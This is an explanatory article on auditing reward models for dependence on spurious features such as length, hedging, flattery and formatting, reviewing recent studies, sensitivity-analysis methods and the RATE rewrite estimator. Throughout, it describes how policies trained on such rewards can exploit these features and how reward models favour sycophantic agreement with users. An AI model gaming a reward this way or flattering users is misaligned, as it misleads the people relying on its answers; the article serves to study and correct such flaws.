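# Auditing reward models for dependence on features they should ignore: one-at-a-time tests and global sensitivity analysis

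## Reward models and the question a sensitivity audit asks

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, that estimates how good the answer is. AI developers use reward models to train language models, adjusting each language model until its answers earn high rewards. This causes problems when the reward also depends on properties that have little to do with quality, such as length, formatting, flattery of the user or a confident tone. In a sensitivity audit, auditors try to find such dependence and measure how large it is. A feature is any measurable property of an answer. It is spurious if the reward should not depend on it when everything relevant to quality stays the same.

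### How a reward model gets its score

Most reward models start out as language models. Developers add a small output layer that produces one number for the whole text, then train the result on comparisons. For a given prompt x, an annotator (a person or another AI model) looks at two answers and marks the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it in this form:

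P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the difference enters the formula, adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change this average. A reward is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, and the comparisons give no direct information about how rewards should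 compare across prompts.

Developers then use the score in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model under training, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers to the same prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the weights. Both procedures favour whatever raises the reward, whether or not it makes the answer better, so Lambert calls the reward a proxy for the real objective.

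### How a merely common feature becomes part of the score

Some bias comes from the annotators. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they may favour a confident answer that is wrong. The reward model then learns this preference. But a reward model can pick up a spurious feature even when the annotators make no mistakes.

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and always choose the more accurate one. In 80 of the pairs, the accurate answer is also longer, because getting the facts right took a few more sentences. A reward model that can detect length but not accuracy minimizes its loss by scoring the longer answer 1.39 higher, since σ(1.39) = 0.8, the share of pairs that the longer answer won. This lowers the average loss from 0.69, the value when both answers score equally, to 0.50. The model then gives the longer answer an extra 1.39 even when that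 answer is wrong and padded, although the annotators judged only accuracy.

Real reward models can detect accuracy to some extent. If they detected it perfectly, length would add nothing to the prediction and training would not favour it. Length helps the prediction where they fail to detect accuracy, so the dependence is probably worst on prompts where quality is hard to assess. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly attributes length bias in practice to longer answers holding more information and so more often containing what the annotator wanted. Lambert lists other biases that preference data can pass on, including a preference for certain formatting, agreement with the user's stated beliefs, and undue weight on how an answer begins.

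### Biases in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for five such dependences in five openly available reward models. Four are recent and strong, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth, a 2023 model built on the language model DeBERTa, is much weaker. It picks the right answer on 26.4% of the items in RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 69.8% to 89.4% for the other four.

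To test length, the team used grade-school maths problems, because their solutions can be lengthened and remain correct. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the team kept one correct and one incorrect attempt, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same language model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often in both versions, but none of the five did. The DeBERTa model was at chance with the concise solution and at 83.7% with the verbose one, so it was rewarding length. The four newer models became less accurate with the verbose solution, and AllenAI's fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and seem to have overcorrected. The rewriting instructions asked for added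 explanation and context as well as more words, so part of the drop may be a fair penalty for padding, but a correct solution should still score above an incorrect one.

Fein and colleagues tested for overconfidence by putting a hedge in front of an answer ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think...") and changing nothing else. A wrong answer should score better with the hedge, but in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, it won more often without it. Hedging the correct answer reduced how often it beat an incorrect one by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

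The sycophancy test added a sentence to the user's message that suggested an answer. The team kept only questions on which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so switching to the user's wrong answer is hard to defend. The models switched in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. When the suggestion was correct, the correct answer should always have stayed on top. It did in 99.6% of cases for AllenAI's model but only 60.2% for the DeBERTa model.

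To test the effect of answer order, the team moved the correct option through positions A to D of a multiple-choice question and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across positions. It ranged from 0.8 points for one Skywork model on a general-knowledge exam to 27.7 points for DeBERTa on maths. When the options were written in a running sentence instead, DeBERTa did better with the correct option last, while the other four models tended to do better with it first.

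Unlike the other four tests, the style measurement did not involve editing any text. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues computed how probable an answer was under that model relative to the other nine. They then correlated this figure with the reward over 4,800 answers. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but text typical of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received higher rewards from all five reward models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This is weaker evidence of a spurious dependence than the other four tests provide, because the calculation does not control for quality, and answers that resemble Qwen2.5's may be better.

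| Reward model | Correct solution wins, concise / verbose (%) | Points lost when correct answer hedges | Switches to user's wrong answer (%) | Spread over answer positions, maths (points) | Mean strength of style correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 / 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 | 27.7 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 / 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 17.2 | 0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 / 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 7.8 | 0.09 |
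| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 / 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 | 10.8 | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 / 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 | 7.6 | 0.11 |

The team also tried to remove the biases. A reward model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, before computing the reward. The researchers averaged these vectors over texts with a feature and over texts without it, took the difference as the feature's direction, and removed the part of every vector that lay along it. This worked well for length. AllenAI's model rose from 56.2% to 75.5% on verbose solutions and lost nothing on concise ones. The penalty for hedging shrank from an average of 22.6 points to almost zero. The paper also classes answer order as a tractable bias, but the results were uneven. On maths questions, the spread fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but hardly moved for two of the Skywork models. Average accuracy on RewardBench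 2 stayed within a point of its original 70.1% after each correction.

Sycophancy was hard to correct. When the correction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it usually removed much of the useful agreement too. On the general-knowledge exam, AllenAI's model switched to wrong suggestions 36.2% of the time, down from 50.0%, but the rate at which a correct suggestion repaired a wrong ranking fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. Fein and colleagues also class style as resistant to correction, but the evidence is less direct and rests partly on how imperfectly a linear classifier could tell the styles apart using the model's internal vectors.

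### Local and global questions

Sensitivity analysis, broadly defined, is the study of how a system's inputs influence its outputs (*The future of sensitivity analysis*). *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) defines it more narrowly, as the study of how to allocate the uncertainty in an output among the uncertain inputs. In an audit, the output is the reward and the inputs are features of the text.

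A local question is how far the reward moves when one text changes in one way, for example when a hedge is added to an answer and everything else stays the same. A global question is how much of the variation in reward is due to a feature such as hedging, across a collection of texts in which many features vary together. The answers can rank features differently. Suppose a hedge lowers the reward by 2 wherever it appears, a bulleted list raises it by 0.5, and the two occur independently. The hedge then has four times the local effect of the list. If one answer in a hundred hedges and half of them use bullets, however, the hedge contributes about 0.04 to the variance of the reward and the bullets about 0.06. A developer worried about what a policy could gain by changing how it writes needs the local figure, while one who wants to know what drives the present rankings needs the global one.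 Training can also change how common each feature is, which changes the global figure.

The length results show how easily the two can differ. In the maths test, a longer rewrite counted against the correct solution with all four newer models. But Fein and colleagues found that the same four models' rewards rise with length over the varied answers in RewardBench 2, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These results don't contradict each other, because longer answers in a benchmark may well be better, and a correlation does not separate length from quality. The rewrite comes closer to isolating length, but only around solutions to school maths problems. Neither result measures the global quantity, which is how much of the reward's variation over all those answers is due to length itself.

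Engineers and environmental scientists faced this problem long before reward models existed. Their computer simulations depend on many uncertain inputs, and they usually tested these by changing one input at a time slightly from a reference value. That works when the inputs' effects add up, but Tarantola and colleagues warn that it can miss influential inputs when effects are nonlinear or when the effect of one input depends on another. They trace the global approach to the 1970s, when Holling and Walters argued for varying a model's parameters simultaneously, over wide ranges. In the early 1990s the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' published a way to divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs and their combinations, and the resulting Sobol' indices became a standard tool. Even so, global methods appear in only about a fifth of the publications on sensitivity analysis that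 Tarantola and colleagues counted.

The warning also applies to reward models. Fein and colleagues changed one feature at a time in their controlled tests, so their figures cannot show, for example, whether a hedge lowers the score more in a long answer than in a short one.

### Detecting a dependence and measuring it

Detecting a dependence means showing that a feature's effect is not zero, while measuring it means estimating the size of that effect in meaningful units. With enough texts, almost any effect becomes detectable. The 4,800 answers in the style analysis were enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.04 from zero, though a correlation that weak accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in the ranking of rewards. Win rates can also make a small effect look large. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the blunt wrong answer above the hedged one in 99.3% of maths questions, so the effect almost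 always has the same sign, but a tiny penalty for hedging would produce the same percentage if it were consistent enough.

Raw reward points do not show how large an effect is either, because each reward model has its own scale. On RewardBench 2, the average gap between good and bad answers is 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 for AllenAI's model, so a one-point penalty is about a tenth of the gap in the first and more than a third in the second. Counting how often a feature overturns a correct ranking, as Fein and colleagues do for hedging, avoids the difference in scale, but the count depends on how close the competing answers' scores already were. A share of the variance has no units, but it depends on which texts the auditor collects. Adding prompts whose answers differ widely in quality will usually lower the share due to length, even though the reward model has not changed.

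## Choosing the features, the output and the distribution

An auditor makes three choices that determine what a sensitivity figure means: the collection of texts, the features the reward should ignore, and the output to analyse. The output can be the raw reward, the reward relative to other answers to the same prompt, or the gap between two answers. In an example below, length accounts for 5% of the variance of one output and 50% of the variance of another, for the same reward model and texts.

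### Which features should the reward ignore?

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give an exact definition of a spurious feature. Write Q(x, y) for the true reward, meaning how good answer y to prompt x really is, and φ₁, …, φ_K for the features on the auditor's list. Feature φᵢ is spurious if

E[Q(x, y) | x, φⱼ(x, y) for every j ≠ i] does not depend on φᵢ(x, y)

A feature φᵢ is spurious if, once the auditor knows the prompt and all the other features, knowing φᵢ does not change the expected quality. The expectation is an average over the audit distribution, the set of prompts and answers on which the auditor measures dependence. A feature that is spurious on one set can therefore be relevant on another.

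Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends on which other features are on the list. In the earlier example of 100 pairs of factual answers, the more accurate answer was also the longer one in 80 pairs. If length is the only feature listed, it predicts quality and counts as relevant. If accuracy is listed too, length counts as spurious, because the annotators cared only about accuracy and length adds no further information about quality. An auditor who omits a real component of quality will therefore tend to mistake spurious features that correlate with it for relevant ones.

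Length is harder to classify in practice. A longer answer can be better because it covers more of the question, but length also tends to come with hedging, flattery and padding. Length will usually count as relevant under the definition, though Lamparth and colleagues concede that a yes-or-no division is crude for a feature that carries some information about quality. They also give a causal version of the definition, in which a feature is spurious if it affects quality only through other features. The two versions agree only under strong assumptions. One of these, which preference data cannot confirm, is that no unlisted factor influences both the features and the quality.

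The auditor can narrow a feature until it is clear whether the reward model should ignore it. For example, it is debatable whether a reward model should ignore length, but it should not give a higher score for sentences that repeat what the answer has already said. Alternatively, the auditor can list coverage of the question as a separate feature and measure the effect of length among answers with the same coverage.

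Nobody observes true quality, so an audit needs a stand-in such as an answer key, human ratings or another AI model's verdict. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model as judge. It counts an attribute as a bias if adding it to answers raises the average reward but the judge picks the answers without it in more than half of cases. This test is stricter than the conditional definition. An attribute that raises the reward but makes no difference to the judge's choices is spurious under the conditional definition, but the paper doesn't count it as a bias.

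People also disagree about quality. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses using the same scoring guide, and the reliability of a single rating was only 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also cite a comparison of two human preference datasets, in which the rule "prefer neutrality over information" matched 58.0% of the relevant choices in one dataset and 40.8% in the other. A neutral tone therefore seems to be preferred in the first and mildly disfavoured in the second. An auditor who calls a feature spurious should state whose judgement of quality they are relying on.

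A feature must also be able to vary while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of exclamation marks and length. A three-word answer has little room for exclamation marks, so their number cannot vary freely once the length is fixed. Counts of bullet points and headers have the same problem, which a yes-or-no indicator largely avoids. If the other features completely determine a feature, it adds no information and is automatically spurious under the definition.

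### Finding features nobody thought to list

Most audits start with familiar features such as length, formatting and flattery, but automated searches can find stranger ones. Wang and colleagues found that a leading reward model from Skywork often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words, at least on questions about political opinions. Their search began with a language model proposing the feature "contains minor spelling or typographical errors", because one sampled answer contained a typo. The reward model scored answers with errors lower, but repeated rounds of varying and testing the proposed feature led to the one about spacing.

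*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, the explainer, to propose such features. The explainer reads a prompt and two answers with different rewards, and describes in plain words what the reward model may have preferred, for example "directly answers the question before providing additional context". Another language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its reward. *RewardExplainer* uses the results to train the explainer to favour proposals that pass both tests over those that do not.

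They evaluated it on 300 new pairs of answers, with three proposals for each pair. For the reward model FsfairX, 48.4% of the proposals from their best explainer passed both tests, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o without this training and 21.1% for an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes. On the other two reward models, the best explainer beat GPT-4o by about six or seven percentage points. More than half of the proposals still failed, and passing is weak evidence because any change in the right direction counts, however small, and a quarter of proposals would pass if edits moved the reward up or down at random.

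To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a proposal only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference on that pair. After merging similar proposals, they had six candidates:

- padding that repeats the content
- formal or prestigious wording
- restating the user's own context
- mentioning adjacent topics
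- more assertive phrasing
- precise statements of uncertainty

Some of the differences are tiny, such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect". Disagreement with a human on one pair does not prove that a feature is spurious, because something else in the pair may have caused the disagreement. Precise uncertainty, for example, improves an answer when the numbers are right. The listed features are therefore only candidates, and each still has to meet the conditional definition.

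Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use a more statistical method designed for text classifiers. A language model reads examples without their labels and writes each suspected pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The researchers run the code on 5,000 examples, test whether the pattern is associated with a label in one part of the data, and repeat the test on the rest. For patterns that pass both tests, a language model removes the pattern from the text while preserving the meaning, and the researchers check whether the classifier's prediction changes.

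That last step matters because a model may not use every pattern in the data. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The edits showed that nine of them influenced a classifier based on the language model BERT, but only six influenced one based on its successor, RoBERTa. One pattern, an "always" or "every" in the first sentence with a "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10 but influenced neither classifier. On two collections of film reviews labelled by sentiment, the statistical tests flagged words that express the sentiment itself, and the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns that had enough examples to test.

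Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark, but ran only the statistical stages and tested no reward model, so their results describe what a reward model could learn from such data. Length and formatting dominated in one subset, and in the safety subset apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so this pattern may be as legitimate as the sentiment words. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates passed the statistical stages, either because the data contain no surface pattern or because the pattern cannot be expressed in code of this kind, which cannot capture topic or style, for example.

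None of these searches is exhaustive. Wang and colleagues found biases in only 7 of 20 topics, and when they planted biases, the search did best with features that were neither rare nor nearly universal in the sampled answers. Sampling can also miss rare features by chance. A feature that occurs in one answer in a hundred has a 37% chance of not appearing in any of 100 independent answers.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, try to estimate how much a search for features has missed. They study human preferences rather than reward models, and combine four discovery methods over several rounds. Suppose the last round improved the prediction of preferences by G, and a fraction μ of its proposals were new. Their upper bound on the value of the undiscovered features is G × μ / (1 − μ), plus an allowance for rare but important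 features. If the last round added 0.4 percentage points of accuracy and 10% of its proposals were new, the bound is about 0.04 points plus the allowance. An auditor could use this bound to decide when to stop searching, but it assumes that more valuable features tend to be found first, and the allowance is only as accurate as the auditor's guess about rare features.

Gaps in the list matter because an index divides the variance only among the listed features. If triple spacing is missing from the list, its effect goes into the unexplained remainder or into the index of a listed feature that occurs with it. Length is an obvious candidate if the auditor counts characters, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does, since every extra space makes the answer longer. Counting words would avoid this. Tests that edit one feature at a time also miss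 any feature that isn't on the list.

### Raw reward, centred reward or margin

Adding the same amount, c(x), to the reward of every answer to a prompt x doesn't change the preferences between those answers under the Bradley–Terry model, or which answer best-of-n selection returns. The amount can differ from prompt to prompt.

The same is true of reinforcement learning in its standard form, where training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives answer y the probability

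π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the policy stays the same.

The raw reward can still vary a lot between prompts, and this variation goes into the denominator of any index computed from that reward. Suppose the reward has a variance of 9 between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, length contributes a variance of 0.5 and everything else another 0.5, with no overlap. These differences in length then explain 0.5/10, or 5%, of the raw variance, but 0.5/1, or 50%, of the variance within prompts. Doubling every prompt's average reward while keeping the gaps between answers the same would not change any preferences, but it would raise the variance between prompts to 36 and lower the raw figure to 1.4%.

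For best-of-n selection and most reinforcement learning, the sensible output to analyse is the centred reward, which is the reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Lamparth and colleagues centre the features in the same way, so an answer's length is compared with the length of other answers to the same question. Without centring, length can look influential just because prompts that call for long answers happen to receive high or low rewards. If a feature matters in the pooled data but hardly matters after centring, the dependence comes from differences between prompts, which the policy cannot exploit.

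The margin, which is the reward of one answer minus that of another answer to the same prompt, also removes c(x). With two answers per prompt, centring gives plus and minus half the margin, so the centred rewards and the margin contain the same information. The margin suits audits of stored preference pairs and helps when comparing reward models. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and scored the preferred answers in a benchmark with each. The median variance of an answer's ten scores ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts. Part of this variance may come from each model having a different zero point, which the margin cancels.

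Raw reward is the right output when the developer compares answers across prompts, for instance to keep the best 30% of a dataset for training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each. Selecting by raw reward gave an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for random selection. When they first subtracted each prompt's average reward, estimated from separately generated answers, the average helpfulness fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models in the main analysis. The largest loss cancelled most of the gain over random selection. The differences in reward between prompts evidently contained information about quality, even though comparisons within a prompt do not determine them.

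Centring can also hide a dependence on the prompt itself. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical answers under two versions of a prompt that differed only in a demographic attribute, such as the user's race or gender. It separated a constant preference for one version from a bonus for answers written for the version being scored. The constant preference doesn't affect GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares answers only within a prompt, but the bonus does, because it rewards the policy for tailoring its answers to the attribute. Both matter to a developer who filters data across prompts.

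### The same reward model on different texts

An auditor can build a balanced set, in which each feature appears in half of the answers and varies independently of the others. This makes effects easy to estimate even for features that are rare in practice, but the resulting shares describe a mix of texts that no system produces. A benchmark comes with quality labels and lets auditors compare reward models, but its mix of answers reflects its makers' choices. Samples from the policy come closest to what the reward model will score during training. However, they may contain too few examples of a rare feature to measure its effect, and their makeup shifts as the policy trains.

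The choice of distribution changes the index even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose a bulleted list always adds 1 point to the centred reward, and everything else contributes a variance of 0.25, independently of lists. If a fraction p of answers to every prompt contain a list, lists contribute a variance of p(1 − p).

| Answers with a list | Variance from lists | Share of variance within prompts |
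|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 26% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 26% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

A balanced set gives a share of 50%. If the samples come from a policy that puts a list in every answer, the share is zero, although removing a list would still lower the score by a point. A low share can mean that the feature has little effect on the score or that it hardly varies in the sample. Reporting the effect in points next to the share lets readers distinguish the two cases.

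A feature's effect in points may depend on the prompts. On a broad mix of 512 prompts, the Skywork model that Wang and colleagues studied favoured only one of seven formatting features, bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. An average over the broad mix would have hidden this preference. The preference is also not obviously spurious, since a reader who wants steps may well be better served by a list. Lamparth and colleagues accordingly treat reliance on a feature as depending on the reward model, the list of features and the distribution together, and ask researchers to state which distribution they used.

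### What to write down before scoring

Three possible outputs, three kinds of distribution and three ways to measure length give an auditor 27 figures to choose from. An auditor who chooses after seeing the scores can make most reward models look good or bad. Fixing the choices in writing beforehand prevents this. For an audit of list formatting, the specification might read as follows.

| Choice | Example entry |
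|---|---|
| Use of the reward | Training a policy with GRPO |
| Reward model | Exact version and input format |
| Feature and measuring rule | 1 if at least three lines start with a bullet or number, otherwise 0 |
| Why the reward should ignore it | The same content in prose is equally useful, except where the user asks for steps or a list |
| Other listed features | Correctness, coverage of the question, word count |
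| Stand-in for true quality | Two human raters, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Output | Reward minus the average over 16 answers to the same prompt |
| Distribution | 16 answers from a named version of the policy to each of 500 training prompts, with how-to requests reported separately |
| Figures to report | Share of variance within prompts, effect in points, standard deviation within prompts |
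| Equivalence margin | The largest effect that will still count as ignoring the feature |
| Outside the audit | Flattery, tone and every other unlisted feature |

The standard deviation is included because a share of variance doesn't measure scale, and scale affects training. In the formula for the best policy, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models with identical rankings and indices can still change a policy by different amounts.

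## Making texts in which only the chosen feature changes

Sensitivity analysis assumes that an analyst can set each input independently. In a flood simulation, an engineer can raise the rainfall from 20 to 30 millimetres without changing the soil or the slope. The features of a text cannot be separated this way. A longer version of an answer, for example, will usually also contain more facts or hedges. If one of these other changes affects the reward, the auditor will wrongly attribute the effect to length.

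Auditors can produce these texts with fixed rules, with templates, or by asking a language model to rewrite an answer. Rules and templates give tight control over the words but suit few features, while a language model can change almost any feature but with much less control. Auditors can also leave the text alone and shift a feature inside the reward model, a technique called steering.

### Rules and templates

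A rule-based edit is a small program that makes the same kind of change to any text, such as removing bold type or putting spaces around punctuation marks. Rules work well for changing formatting, spacing and order, and in programming answers they can change the comments without changing the code that runs. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied such edits to RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. In RewardBench's maths questions, the correct solution always gave its result in a box and the incorrect one always gave it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats while leaving the reasoning unchanged could lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

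Even an edit that changes only the chosen feature can justify a different score. An answer wrapped in ten quotation marks means the same as before but looks worse. Wu and colleagues therefore edit both answers in a pair and check whether the ranking changes. This test misses any penalty the two answers share. If the quotation marks lower every answer's score by two points, the ranking stays the same, although a policy could gain two points by avoiding them.

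A template is a fixed piece of text with a slot that the auditor fills in different ways. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), for example, puts "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the same response. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds notes such as "92% of reviewers found this helpful" to answers that language models are prompted to grade. Templates work well for hedges, opinions and claims about the author, because the answer itself does not change.

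The wording of the template can greatly affect a model's scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) had five reward models choose the more pleasant of two described situations. When the user's message asked whether the situation was pleasant and the "answer" was just the description, the models chose correctly 42% to 59% of the time, which is close to guessing. When the message asked for a description of a pleasant situation, they scored 69% to 79%. The unnatural exchange was evidently much of the reason for the low scores.

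Filling a slot can also force changes elsewhere in the sentence. The same study swapped pronouns in short sentences, and in 34 of 240 pairs, replacing a singular pronoun with "they" also changed "was" to "were". The reward model ArmoRM scored "they" above "she" in 71% of those pairs and in 50% of the others, so some of the apparent gender preference came from the change in verb.

Templates may also exaggerate effects. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how far apart language models place demographic groups in their internal representations, and the distance roughly halved when natural paraphrases replaced the template sentences. That experiment did not involve reward models, but it is a good reason to use several templates and report how much the results vary between them. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) found that small changes in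 wording could push the measured bias in different directions.

### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can make a whole answer more technical, more cheerful or vaguer, which rules and templates can't do. But it often changes other things too, even when the auditor tells it not to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whichever feature it was supposed to change. When the text was a question, the model often answered it instead of rewriting it. One film review, rewritten to sound positive, still gave the film "a 2 instead of a 1" and then called it the best. Some features also don't naturally apply to some texts. For example, GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes so that it was about folding them "so that they're annoyingly the same size".

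Removing a feature seems harder than adding one. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini do both on 50 pairs of answers, and two language models graded each edit from 1 to 10 for how well it changed the feature while preserving the rest. With a plain instruction, one judge's scores averaged 9.38 for additions and 7.97 for removals. That judge's averages rose to 9.60 and 9.32 when a model first picked out the words that expressed the feature and the rewriter worked from those. This method also skipped features that did not clearly distinguish the two answers, so some of the gain may come from easier cases.

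### Cancelling errors by rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to get a sound estimate from imperfect rewrites. Suppose an auditor wants to know how a confident tone affects the reward. The naive method subtracts the average reward of the other answers from that of the confident ones, so the result includes the effects of every difference between the two groups. If the confident answers happen to contain more typos, the penalty for typos lowers the estimated effect of confidence.

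Comparing each answer with a rewritten version of itself is better, because the topic and most of the content stay fixed. It is still biased, because only one of the two texts has been through the rewriter. The original has typos and the rewrite does not. RATE solves this by comparing two rewrites:

1. Label each answer 1 if it has the feature and 0 if it does not.
2. Have the language model rewrite the answer to the opposite value.
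3. Have it rewrite the result back to the original value.
4. Score both rewrites and ignore the original's score.
5. Subtract the reward of the version without the feature from the reward of the version with it, and average over all answers.

Write Re(y, w) for the result of rewriting answer y so that the feature has value w. The difference for answer i is then

δᵢ = R(xᵢ, Re(Re(yᵢ, 0), 1)) − R(xᵢ, Re(yᵢ, 0)) if the answer has the feature

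δᵢ = R(xᵢ, Re(yᵢ, 1)) − R(xᵢ, Re(Re(yᵢ, 1), 0)) if it does not

The average of δᵢ over all answers estimates the feature's average effect. Averaging only over answers that originally had the feature, or only over those that lacked it, gives the average effect for that group, and the effects for the two groups can differ.

In the invented example below, confidence adds 0.5 points and typos subtract 2. Answers A and B are confident and full of typos, while C and D are neither. The rewriter fixes every typo.

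| Answer | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (confident, typos) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| B (confident, typos) | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| C (neither) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D (neither) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The naive method gives 2.5 − 4.0 = −1.5, so the reward model appears to penalise confidence heavily. One rewrite gives −0.5, which still has the wrong sign. Two rewrites give the correct 0.5.

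Suppose the off-target changes in a rewrite raise the reward by e₁ on average for the n₁ answers that had the feature, and by e₀ for the n₀ answers that did not. The estimate from a single rewrite is then off by (n₀e₀ − n₁e₁)/(n₀ + n₁), which is (0 − 4)/4 = −1 in the example. If the two groups are the same size and the off-target changes raise the reward equally in both, the errors cancel after one rewrite. The second rewrite matters most when the groups differ in something that the rewriter changes, or when the auditor wants the effect for one group alone.

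### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that two assumptions are sufficient for RATE to be correct on average and for its error to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers. They do not claim that the assumptions always hold.

The first assumption is that the off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the rewriter adds a bulleted list when it makes an answer more confident and removes the list when it makes the answer less confident. If confidence is worth 0.5 points and the list is worth 0.4, RATE estimates the effect of confidence as 0.9, and further rewrites do not remove the error.

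Some features can hardly change without breaking this assumption. In one published sentiment sample, the original answer described what a criminal justice degree can do, and the first rewrite, which made the sentiment negative, described what it cannot do. ArmoRM's reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the positive claim. RATE counts the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, although the factual claim also changed.

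The formal version of the assumption also requires that the number of typos left after rewriting not depend on the number in the original. If the rewriter fixes only half of them each time, the penalty for answer A falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0.5. The first rewrite scores 2.0 and the second 3.0, so the estimated effect for A is 1.0, twice the true value. A third rewrite would reveal the problem, because it has the same feature value as the first and should receive the same reward on average, but it would score 2.75 instead of 2.0.

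The second assumption is that the features the rewriter alters add to the reward separately from the feature under test. In the example, confidence must add the same amount to the reward of a clean answer as to that of one full of typos. Suppose it adds 0.5 for clean answers and nothing for the others. The true average over the four originals is then 0.25, but RATE still gives 0.5 because it scores only clean text. That figure is correct for the rewriter's text, which may be close to what a modern policy produces, but wrong for the audit distribution.

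### How well RATE works

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a feature whose effect should be zero, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel, then scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX. One review with typos in 30% of its words began "It wsa great" and scored −7.6. Its first rewrite began "Great to see" and the second "It was great", and both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for the vowel, while comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as typos became more frequent, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

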